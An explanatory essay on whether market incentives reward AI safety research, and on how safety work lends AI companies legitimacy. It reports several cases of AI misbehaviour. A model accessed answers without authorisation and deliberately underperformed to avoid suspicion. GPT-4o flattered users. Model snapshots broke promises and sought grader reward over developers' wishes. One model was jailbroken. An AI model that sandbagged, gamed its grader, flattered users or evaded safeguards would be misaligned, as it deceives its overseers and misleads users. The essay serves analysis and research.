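Misuse harms third parties. Amazon's researchers were only testing when they got around Fable 5's safeguards, but a criminal with a similar method would have had victims. In the discussion below Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a teacher of media students describes asking Microsoft's Bing image generator, year after year, for menthol cigarette advertisements aimed at toddlers. It produced them every time until recently, when it began to refuse. Because the customer in such a case gets what he asked for, the company has a commercial reason to refuse only if a court, a regulator or a newspaper makes it suffer some of the consequences. Anthropic had a new classifier ready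 in under three weeks after the government forced Fable 5 off the market, while Bing produced the cigarette advertisements for years.

Harms to later people are the hardest to document because they haven't happened yet, so the best available evidence is a harmless early version. Højmark and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's own safety report on Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." This spoiled only one test, but a future system might do the same with something important and be clever enough not to get caught. A company that expects to be around by then has some reason to prevent this, but it has to spend the money now, and a competitor that doesn't may release its next model sooner.

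One flaw can cause more than one of these harms. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a nuisance to programmers today, but the same behavior could be disastrous in a system that runs a laboratory. A company might therefore fix only the part of the problem that customers notice.

### If safety sells

Optimists have a good argument that the market will solve most safety problems. An unreliable agent with access to a firm's bank account can ruin the firm, a much greater loss than the few minutes an unreliable chatbot wastes. As customers hand over longer tasks, they can check less of the work, so they should be willing to pay more for a system they can trust. Optimists also expect courts and insurers to make developers pay for much of the harm to third parties. Even preventing deception in advanced systems has commercial value, since a developer that could rule it out would have the only AI that a bank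 could run unsupervised overnight, and its competitors would have to catch up. If this argument is right, demand for safety will grow as AI becomes more dangerous.

A participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* argues that a company that can't align a model can't deploy it, and so earns nothing from it. A product can only be so destructive before its maker gets sued, arrested or regulated. In the same discussion, Sam Marks of Anthropic points out that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also thinks progress on the deeper problems would very likely improve today's models, in which case research aimed at the distant future would pay for itself now.

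Anthropic has said since 2023 that it hopes for a "race to the top", in which competition pushes developers to solve safety problems. Mowshowitz reads its 2026 share prospectus as treating alignment mostly as ordinary business. That reading supports the hope only up to a point, because companies spend money on ordinary business, but this is no reason to expect them to spend more on it than they get back.

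There is little independent evidence that buyers reward safety. Marks calls alignment a "secondary" axis of competition and says that intelligence is still by far the main one, since very smart models are valuable even if they aren't that aligned. His employer has the most to gain from the opposite view, so his remark is stronger evidence than the same remark from a critic. One sceptic in the discussion of Dai's essay points to the American military. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". This is a single purchase by an unusual customer, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that misbehaviour deters buyers.

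Some customers left Claude because its safeguards kept interrupting them, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that customers don't value safety. Those safeguards mainly protect third parties, and someone who resents them may still care a great deal whether the model does his own work honestly. The ideal test would offer buyers two equally capable models at the same price, one safer than the other. Fable and Mythos come close, but Anthropic decides who may have Mythos, so their sales don't measure what customers prefer.

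### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and the change made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was partly a change in what OpenAI rewarded. During reinforcement learning, the company scores answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and weights each score. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

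For example, suppose a candid answer gets 1 point more than a flattering one on the main score, but the flattering answer gets 1.5 points more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the main score has a weight of 0.8 and the user ratings 0.2, the candid answer scores higher overall by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points. If each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.25 points. Training then makes flattery more common, although neither score has changed for any answer.

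Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before a launch checked for flattery. The company went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

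This case complicates the idea that companies will fix problems that harm their customers, because such harm gives a company a reason to act only if customers notice it and know where it came from. Most of the harm fell on ChatGPT's users, yet they rated the model well. Someone who hears that his rash plan is brilliant enjoys the conversation and suffers for it later, perhaps without ever blaming the chatbot. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

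OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as optimists can fairly point out, but the flattery was obvious. Milder flattery that people liked and nobody traced to the model might have earned excellent ratings and stayed in the product permanently. OpenAI's remedy was to rely less on ratings. It promised to test for flattery before each release and to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when users approve of the new model.

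### Pleasing the grader

GPT-4o learned to please the users who pressed its feedback buttons. A model can also learn to do whatever earns a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training, regardless of what its users and developers want. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, call this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

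Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model was serving its developers or seeking reward by changing what it believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictitious memos, articles and blog posts, some of which described a grader that favoured one style of programming and OpenAI leaders who favoured another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on versions with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. A model that serves its developers should follow the leaders' supposed preference in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader's.

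The documents have to give the two parties conflicting wishes. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and the models assumed the other wanted the same, so a model that copied the grader's style might have been trying to please its users. The documents also must not describe how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the description.

To measure the effect, the researchers took the rate *R* at which a model used a given style in each condition and calculated

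Δ = logit *R*(grader wants it, leaders don't) − logit *R*(leaders want it, grader doesn't),

where logit *p* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logit stops the measure from flattening out when a model already uses a style almost always or almost never. As a check, the team trained three models to serve the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders, and tried to identify each from its behaviour. This worked well for the first and last. The model trained to serve users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because it had learned its role less thoroughly.

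The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictitious European law. When the documents described a conflict between any two of the other three instead, the results changed much less across snapshots. The model had become more sensitive to its grader in particular, though the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

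Few people care about programming style, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and leaders who insisted on honesty, or the reverse.

| Share of promises broken | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
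|---|---|---|
| Grader wants the task done, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task done | 24% | 9% |
| Δ, calculated from these shares | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader wanted the task done roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by nearly 70. The late snapshot could be very honest, but only when it thought honesty would earn a good score. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

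The experiment shows the effect of capability training alone. OpenAI didn't sell these snapshots, and its safety training may have removed some of the tendency. The experiment also covers a narrow range of tasks, nearly all in programming, where developers apply the most reinforcement learning. But Højmark and colleagues mention signs of something similar in recent commercial models. Anthropic found internal traces of attention to a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where grading appeared in neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning.

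Reward-seeking is a problem for the optimists' argument because ordinary customer tests can't detect it. A customer can tell whether an agent passes his checks, but a good reward-seeker will pass them. If he catches it cheating and complains, the developer will train it to stop, but the model may learn only that this sort of cheating now lowers its score. The customer will be satisfied because he no longer sees the fault, though the model may still cheat where nobody is looking. Removing the tendency itself might also reduce the model's performance. When Anthropic suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell. That suggests, though it doesn't prove, that some of the performance a developer wants to sell depends on the model's attention to its grader.

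Still, OpenAI helped conduct this study and let outsiders work on unreleased versions of its model. Companies evidently do fund some research into faults their customers can't see. Their motives may be partly commercial even here, because reward-seeking is related to the cheating that customers do complain about. In the same study, a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b became much more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences after learning to cheat on programming tests. Swapping those preferences changed its choice of style by 86 percentage points on average, up from 33 before. For Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15.

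### Safety that comes free with capability

Some safety scores improve whenever a company builds a better model, whether or not anyone there cares about safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates which ones.

They began by measuring general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test so that its average was 0 and its variance 1. A technique called principal component analysis then found the weighting of the tests along which the models differed most. If *B*_ij is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j*, and *w*_j is the weight of that test, then

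capability score of model *i* = Σ_j *B*_ij *w*_j.

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property, and compared the two rankings. When there are no ties, the correlation between them is

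ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*_i² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of models and *d*_i is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, or 100 per cent, and opposite rankings give −100 per cent. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 40 per cent as low.

They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A negative figure therefore means that the more capable models tended to be less safe:

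| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −31% |
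| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. Most of the strongly correlated ones in the table measure things customers pay for, such as accurate and likeable answers. Knowledge of biological weapons, which endangers third parties, grew as the models improved. Flattery is again the exception, since it harms the customer and still got worse. In the two ethics tests, more capable models were better at recognising what was right but tended to behave worse in the games.

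Ren and colleagues found another drawback of making models pleasant to talk to. Chat models were worse than base models, which developers have trained only to predict text, at matching their confidence to their accuracy, with an average error 11.5 per cent higher. A customer who tries a chatbot for ten minutes will notice whether it is polite much sooner than whether its confidence is justified.

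The correlations can help detect safety-washing. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce an advance in safety. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a benchmark of this kind, a set of questions about people from different social groups, as a measure of safety. The questions contained enough information to determine the answer, and the designers had included them for comparison with a set that didn't. Scores on the informative questions had a 77 per cent correlation with capability.

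Work on the benchmarks at the top of the table can still be worthwhile, because the figures compare different models, and a safety technique can improve any one of them a lot. For example, OpenAI's feedback training greatly improved GPT-3's answers on TruthfulQA without making the model larger. The correlations also don't establish causes. The companies with the most capable models may also have spent the most on refining them, which would raise both scores. And a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test that measured nothing would have one too.

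Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from distant dangers to present research, a counterproductive guide. Their data can't support such a broad claim, because they left out several areas of safety that had no well-established benchmarks, such as making models' reasoning transparent and finding hidden backdoors. Nobody yet knows how to measure many of the dangers that theorists worry about most. Ren and colleagues showed that one popular test of supervision is really a science quiz. If other current tests are too, researchers need better ones, but supervising a superintelligence would still be difficult.

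The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning with problems that a computer can mark. Some of the correlations have probably changed. Resistance to jailbreaks, for instance, now depends partly on separate classifiers, so a model's own capability predicts it less well. Højmark and colleagues have newer evidence that training for capability can make honesty more conditional, but they followed only one line of models and didn't calculate correlations of this kind. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the analysis as training methods change.

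### Legible and illegible problems

Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, sorts safety problems by whether company leaders and officials understand them. A problem is legible if they understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a system's release while the problem remains unsolved. He suggests that for most companies, a model that would help terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem, while for xAI the most legible one may be "wokeness". A problem is illegible if leaders may well go ahead without solving it because it is obscure, hard to follow or in a common blind spot.

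Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists safety problems that he has spent years trying to explain, including these three: AI systems may coordinate so well that power and resources become concentrated, people who are trying to do good tend to neglect risks, and AI may need to be competent at philosophy before anyone can trust it to help with safety research. Customers are unlikely to cancel a subscription over any of these problems.

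Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems does little to prevent catastrophe and may even do harm. Suppose a company will release a very powerful system as soon as it solves a legible problem, in 2030, but a lethal, illegible problem won't be solved until 2031. The world is then in danger for a year. A researcher who solves the legible problem a year early brings the release forward to 2029 and doubles the dangerous period. If she speeds up work on the illegible problem by a year instead, the danger disappears. It also disappears if she explains that problem well enough to persuade the company to wait, so Dai thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He recommends that she then move on to a more obscure problem.

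John Wentworth, another safety researcher, thinks the harm is more direct because people often make progress on legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse. His central example is RLHF. This could happen through reward-seeking, since training against visible misbehaviour may leave a model that misbehaves only where people can't see it.

Dai's argument depends on what one of his critics calls the "halt assumption", that leaders would hold a system back because of an unsolved problem they understood. If the company in the example is going to release its system in 2029 whatever happens, solving the legible problem by then makes the release safer without bringing it forward. Several participants in the discussion think this is closer to the truth, and expect competition to push companies into releasing systems they know to be dangerous. Dai answers that his argument still applies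 to whatever problems do delay a release, but that may leave very few.

News that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic prompted Dai to write. One critic uses Carlsmith's work there, on the document that sets out how Claude should behave, as a counterexample. The critic argues that Anthropic would be unlikely to delay a model because this document was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and powerful AI would arrive just as soon.

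Researchers have other reasons not to abandon legible problems. They can often make more progress on a problem once they can produce it in the laboratory, which is also when it becomes easy to explain. Work on a half-understood problem can also help other people understand it. For example, if every published defence against jailbreaks fails, the failures are an argument for caution. People also disagree about which problems are illegible. One participant points out that many researchers who study current models believe they too are working on things that company leaders don't yet appreciate but will by the time it matters.

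Raemon, a regular writer on LessWrong, used Dai's distinction against Marks in the discussion of *What just happened?*. He argued that companies will solve legible problems anyway, so outsiders who help them gain little. He also argued that solving these problems early doesn't help, because an alarming incident will sooner or later make executives and politicians pay attention and give researchers real misbehaviour to study. The world will then have about as much time to use what it learns as it would have had after an earlier incident. If safety researchers hadn't helped companies move faster, there would also have been more years before the incident to think about the difficult problems that nobody pays for. Raemon therefore presumes that commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless" unless someone can give a specific reason to think otherwise, such as an overhang.

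A reply to Raemon identifies a gap in this argument. A problem can be obvious enough for a company to spend money on without being obvious enough for the whole world to stop until it is solved, which is a much higher standard. Researchers can count on having enough time after an incident only if the problem meets that higher standard. Otherwise companies will keep releasing models while they work on the problem, and having a solution a year earlier may prevent a year of harm.

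OpenAI's handling of flattery shows how wide this gap can be within one company. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this had led to a test that could block a launch. OpenAI did test models for hallucination (the invention of facts) and deception, but it used the results more to track general progress than to block launches. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Flattery affected OpenAI's release decisions only after the public had used the product for a weekend. Getting several competing companies and their governments to wait would be harder still.

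The same reply accepts a weaker version of Raemon's argument. The more legible a problem is, the more likely somebody will eventually put enough money and effort into it, so one more researcher makes less difference than she might expect. That is a good reason to favour neglected problems, including ones with no commercial use. But whether an extra researcher on a legible problem does any harm depends on whether the company would have waited for the solution before releasing its model. Before the rollback, OpenAI plainly wouldn't have waited to fix a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, though Anthropic says it did wait because of the risk that a model like Mythos would be misused.

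## How can sincere safety research lend legitimacy to the company that uses it?

Safety research can help a company by changing what people think of it, even when the research doesn't bring a release forward. Sociologists call this benefit legitimacy. Under the most widely used definition, from Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), an organisation is legitimate if people generally perceive or assume that its actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of the society around it.

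Safety research can contribute to all three kinds of legitimacy in Suchman's scheme. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a bank accepts an AI company because the company's chatbot doesn't embarrass the bank. Moral legitimacy comes from approval, as when people approve of a company because it looks for dangers in its own products. Cognitive legitimacy comes from habit, when people understand what the organisation does and can't easily imagine the world without it.

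The perception that makes a company legitimate may be accurate, so a company can gain legitimacy without deceiving anyone. It also doesn't need to be liked, just as many people dislike their bank without thinking it should close. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman helped to write, dropped "desirable" from the definition of legitimacy because the word led researchers to confuse legitimacy with status and reputation.

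Deephouse and colleagues distinguish four states of organisational legitimacy. An organisation is "proper" if people have recently examined it and approved. It is "accepted", which is more secure, if nobody thinks of examining it. It is "debated" if people openly disagree about it, and "illegitimate" if society thinks it should change radically or cease to exist. For example, a long-established food company is accepted by most shoppers and proper to food inspectors, until an outbreak of listeria makes it debated. The leading AI companies are plainly debated, so they have a lot to gain from greater legitimacy.

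Legitimacy helps a company win customers. Many people who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with an illegal bookmaker, even at much better odds. People also stop asking a legitimate organisation to justify itself, a benefit sociologists have stressed since the 1970s. Deephouse and colleagues use an old distinction between performance challenges, in which critics accuse an organisation of doing its job badly, and value challenges, in which they question whether anyone should be doing that job. "Is this chatbot safe enough?" is a performance challenge, and "Should a private company be building a superintelligence?" is a value challenge. Good safety research helps to answer the first question, but the company gains undeserved legitimacy if people then stop asking the second.

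### Real and cosmetic work

Safety-washing is a form of what critics of technology companies call ethics washing. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed the definitions of ethics washing and found that in all of them an organisation signals a commitment to ethics but its conduct or intentions fall short. They prefer to judge by conduct, because outsiders can observe it.

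On their account, an ethics office can be purely symbolic even if its staff are thoughtful and sincere, as long as the rest of the company is free to ignore it. Their example is an advisory council on AI that Google announced in March 2019. Its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year, and Google's developers didn't have to follow their advice. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after protests about who was on it.

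Most people can't tell a symbolic office from a powerful one, and they have little reason to spend time investigating every company they deal with, so they rely on cues. Deephouse and colleagues describe research on "legitimacy spillover", in which people judge an unfamiliar organisation by how they feel about others connected with it. A respected scientist who works for the company is such a connection, whether or not the company follows her advice.

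Real and cosmetic work can therefore have the same effect on people who don't look closely, but real work holds up better when someone does. Google's council collapsed almost at once, while a safety technique that outsiders can test keeps reassuring people after they have tested it, so sincere research better serves a company that wants lasting legitimacy.

Safety research can be valuable even when it lends a company legitimacy. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes how companies used talk of ethics to argue for light regulation, and how their critics then came to dismiss moral philosophy itself as a cover for bad behaviour, a mistake she calls "ethics bashing". Critics of alignment research could make the same mistake. A classifier that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent still does so when the company uses it in marketing. Bietti wants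 people to use moral philosophy to compare policies, including the policy of letting companies regulate themselves. Safety research could serve the same purpose if its results helped outsiders decide what a company should be allowed to do.

### Five audiences

The mechanism is simplest with recruits. A safety team gives idealistic people a reason to join, and the company can tell engineers it hires for other work that they are helping to pay for the safety team. Recruiters may never have used this second pitch. Sam Marks of Anthropic made it up to illustrate Ngo's argument, and nobody in the discussion reported hearing it from a recruiter.

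There is better evidence that a safety rationale attracts people. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Schulman's argument about honesty was apparently enough to bring several alignment-minded researchers to WebGPT, the project that OpenAI later turned into ChatGPT. This is one person's recollection, but Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time and names three of the researchers. Career advice may have had a similar effect on a larger scale. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* reports that the advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranked technical work on alignment as the most valuable career it knew of. A young engineer who believed this could see a job at OpenAI or Anthropic as a form of charity.

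Safety research does not win over every recruit. Habryka says that among the people around him, having worked for an AI company badly hurts someone's reputation, especially if the job was making models more capable. Another participant contrasted this circle with the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, and where company staff seem to be the experts and have a lot of money. Working for an AI company can therefore raise a person's standing in that wider movement.

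For the public, the most direct evidence comes from someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy department in 2018 and described the work in the discussion of *What just happened?*. The department advised researchers who were asked about extinction risk to say that such alarmism was unhelpful and came from science fiction. They were also to say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design" and that the company had a team of experts working on it, and then to change the subject to medicine or the climate.

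That answer was partly true, since the safety team existed, but nobody could honestly promise that AI would be safe. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind then, remembers the safety team as unusual there for taking artificial general intelligence seriously. The company was using the team to calm people about a danger that worried the team itself. The department also discouraged researchers from discussing that danger in public, and the safety team could publish more freely only after months of internal lobbying. Ngo blames middle managers who didn't understand the technology, rather than DeepMind's leaders, and says that things steadily improved.

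This is a single anonymous recollection, and it shows what the company tried to do, not whether anybody believed it. Surveys might have shown whether people did, but Deephouse and colleagues note that researchers seldom ask the general public about the legitimacy of particular organisations. Advertising is also only suggestive evidence. The Gradient says that Anthropic's product pages were full of references to its alignment work. It calls "helpful, honest and harmless" Claude's biggest selling point, but gives no sales figures to support this.

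Investors have a financial reason to care about legitimacy. A company that the public and the government accept is less likely to face a ban or a ruinous lawsuit, so its shares should be worth more. There is less evidence about investors, though, than about any other audience. According to Deephouse and colleagues, management researchers have tested whether legitimacy affects share prices and the value of companies' first share offerings, but that work is about other industries. In AI, the best clue is Anthropic's prospectus, which in Mowshowitz's reading played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic apparently didn't expect investors to pay extra for such sacrifices. They may still like safety research that costs them nothing or helps to sell the product.

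Safety research can reassure regulators in two ways. They may decide that a law is unnecessary because the company is dealing with the problem itself, a use of ethics that Bietti criticizes. The Gradient essay adds that if alignment is as hard as the companies say, officials may conclude they should leave it to the experts, most of whom work for the companies. The essay also accuses OpenAI of lobbying for weaker rules while publicly asking for government involvement.

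Regulators may instead check the safety work and make it a condition of doing business. British Columbia did this in forestry by giving timber contracts only to companies that could show that they and their subcontractors met acceptable safety standards. This kind of legitimacy is much easier to defend because the company has to earn it from a regulator that can refuse approval.

A good reputation doesn't guarantee lenient treatment. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic's best models off the market over a jailbreak that the company considered trivial, although few developers had done more to look responsible.

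The last audience is the researchers themselves. Robin Berjon, who writes about technology and its governance, says companies use ethics to reassure their own employees as well as the public. He adds that people who thought they were doing good have caused most of the misery in history. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, describes how this could happen at an AI company. He argues that people rarely decide to do harm for money. Their beliefs shift gradually until the well-paid and prestigious job looks harmless or even helpful. He thinks intelligence doesn't prevent this, because clever people find better justifications.

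The evidence that sincere safety research lends legitimacy to a company consists mostly of personal accounts. Ngo admits that he once voted down an essay urging people to challenge the AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He says he is now horrified by how sycophantic he was. Irving, who led DeepMind's Sparrow project, later moved to the British government's AI Security Institute. He still thinks the arguments for doing safety work inside companies are often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day."

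Admissions like these are more credible than accusations from outsiders, since making them goes against the person's own interest. But they come from the minority who changed their minds and wrote about it, so they don't show how common the experience is. Some people were never reassured. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team says he told everyone involved with WebGPT that its safety rationale was obviously bad.

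### The history of a label

*What just happened?* is an attempt to explain how so many sincere people came to do work that its author thinks they should have been wary of. Ngo's answer is that the meaning of "alignment research" gradually stretched. In a simplified version that he gives in the discussion, it happened like this:

1. Early researchers, including Christiano before he joined OpenAI, worked directly on the hard parts of alignment.
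2. At OpenAI, Christiano developed RLHF, which he justified as preparation for work on the hard parts.
3. Amodei built much larger language models, which he justified partly as giving people like Christiano better models to study.
4. Nobody publicly challenged these justifications, so Amodei came to be a leading example of someone who cares about alignment, and this helped him to build Anthropic.

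Each justification depended on the one before. Ngo worries that such a chain can become circular, where everyone's work counts as alignment research because it helps someone else's, and nobody works on the original problem.

Ngo's account of Christiano is a good example of how trust in a person can lend legitimacy to a company. Christiano was thoughtful, and his predictions about AI were holding up well. People took this as a reason to trust OpenAI's whole strategy, although he opposed parts of it internally. Ngo found no public criticism of the company from Christiano's years there. Few employees criticise their employers in public, and Ngo says he did no better himself. But while Christiano stayed silent, outsiders had no way of knowing that he didn't support everything OpenAI was doing.

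Early on at DeepMind, Shane Legg, a co-founder who had given talks about the dangers of AI, set up both the technical safety team and a secretive group trying to build general intelligence, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". Later, people there argued that language models were a safer route to general intelligence than agents trained by reinforcement learning, so speeding up language models would be good for safety. Alignment researchers at all three companies then applied reinforcement learning to their language models, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. This seems rather weak evidence, because a language model with some feedback training could still be safer than an agent that had learned everything through trial and error.

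Ngo thinks the stretching continues at Anthropic, which is trying to automate alignment research. He expects this work to speed up AI much more than its supporters think, because a model that is good at alignment research will also be good at other AI research.

He also objects to stretching the term to cover keeping chatbots inoffensive. Of the six kinds of harm in an early Anthropic paper on harmful outputs, he counts three as ideological and two more as common pretexts for censorship. His view of which harms are political is itself political, and many people would want a chatbot not to produce extremist propaganda. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make the related but nonpartisan point that alignment techniques make a model follow whatever values somebody chooses. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must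 refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, but they say that their fellow researchers have come to hear the word "alignment" as good in itself. In Suchman's terms, the word has acquired cognitive legitimacy, which gives an advantage to any project described with it.

Ngo concludes that no widely shared definition of alignment research now identifies work that reliably does good, and that people should stop using the term as a rallying cry. He argues that people who keep achieving the opposite of what they intended, and don't hold one another to account for it, can't be trusted with great power, though he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

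### Self-deception or honest disagreement?

Ngo's history depends heavily on the idea that researchers were rationalising, or finding respectable reasons for what they already wanted to do. One critic in the discussion of *What just happened?* thinks honest disagreement explains at least as much. A researcher who expects AI systems to do 90 per cent of the work of aligning their successors will worry less about advancing capabilities than one who expects people to do it. Others care more about making the future good if humanity survives than about raising its chances of survival. Researchers with these views could do everything Ngo describes without fooling themselves.

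It is hard to test whether a researcher is sincere or self-deceived, because both will have a plausible argument for carrying on. Ngo's best evidence is that Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF originally didn't mention ChatGPT. But Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does theoretical research, which is an odd choice for people seeking prestige. Ngo replies that a few years at a leading company bring most of the prestige a person will get there.

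Yudkowsky, a severe critic of most alignment research, praised OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper because the team had realised that its method would break down under optimisation pressure and had measured when. Ngo admitted that this praise moved him a little towards thinking RLHF was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to delay an influential paper on how models improve with size, after readers told him that OpenAI had held it back for about six months.

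Ngo proposes treating arguments about what would have happened otherwise as rationalisations unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. One of his critics replies that this would rule out too many good plans, and that it is better for people to do their honest best with uncertain questions, even if some fool themselves.

The same critic thinks Ngo's argument is missing a step. Most of the people Ngo accuses acknowledged that speeding up AI was harmful but said the benefits of their research justified it. To show that they failed by their own standards, Ngo would have to weigh the harm against the benefits, which he says he can't do reliably. He replies that nobody else can either. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claimed to be sure that the benefits were larger, but it leaves open whether the research did more good than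 harm.

The critic and a participant called Tom also disagree about what to compare the present with. If *A*(*c*) measures how well aligned AI systems are once they reach capability *c*, safety researchers may have caused AI to reach *c* months sooner and still have raised *A*(*c*), so that today's models behave better than equally capable ones would have without these researchers. The critic thinks this is what happened. Tom agrees that the field has probably not made alignment worse in this sense, but prefers to compare it with what its members could easily have done instead. If they had all refused to work on capabilities, most of Anthropic's technical staff might have been doing safety research, and *A*(*c*) would be higher still. The critic considers this standard unfair. People in effective altruism who moved from animal welfare to other causes could have done more for animals by staying,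 but nobody would say that they had made animals worse off.

Both could be right, since one is asking whether the field has helped and the other whether it has helped as much as it could. And the label would reassure recruits even if Ngo were wrong about everybody's motives. A recruit who hears that building a chatbot is alignment research will be just as reassured if the person telling him believes it.

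### When is the trust deserved?

Some of this legitimacy is clearly deserved. If a company's research makes its product safer, people should trust the product more. But that trust shouldn't extend to dangers the research didn't address.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected harm from a company's work is 100 units: 30 from misuse, 10 from faulty answers and 60 from losing control of a later system. Its researchers halve the first two, so the total falls to 15 + 5 + 60 = 80. Someone who reads that the company has halved the risks it measures, and assumes the same of the rest, will put the total at 50. Only the drop from 100 to 80 justifies more trust in the company. If the safer product also brings in enough money to speed up AI development and raise the expected harm from losing control from 60 to 80, the total returns to 100, and the company has earned no extra trust overall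 even though its product is safer.

People easily trust a chatbot too much because its politeness is so visible. An essay in The Gradient reports that ChatGPT and Claude, asked to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both produced a shy, studious girl called Mei who resented her parents' high expectations. Two answers prove little about how common such stereotypes are, but they show that a model can avoid offensive words and still produce clichés.

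Safety research might also justify some trust in a company indirectly, as evidence of its character. A company that works to reduce today's risks may do the same with future ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a company that didn't care about safety would be to do the same research. Suppose you think a company is equally likely to care about safety for its own sake or not. If 95 per cent of caring companies and 90 per cent of uncaring ones would pay for a classifier that lets them launch a product, then learning that the company has paid for one raises the probability that it cares from 50 per cent to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of caring companies but only 10 per cent of uncaring ones would pay for research that brings in no money, then learning that the company has paid for such research raises the probability from 50 per cent to 0.60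 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86 per cent.

The research that best complements a company's products is the weakest evidence of the company's motives. It can make a chatbot much safer, but that is no reason to think the company would give up a profitable product to avoid a disaster.

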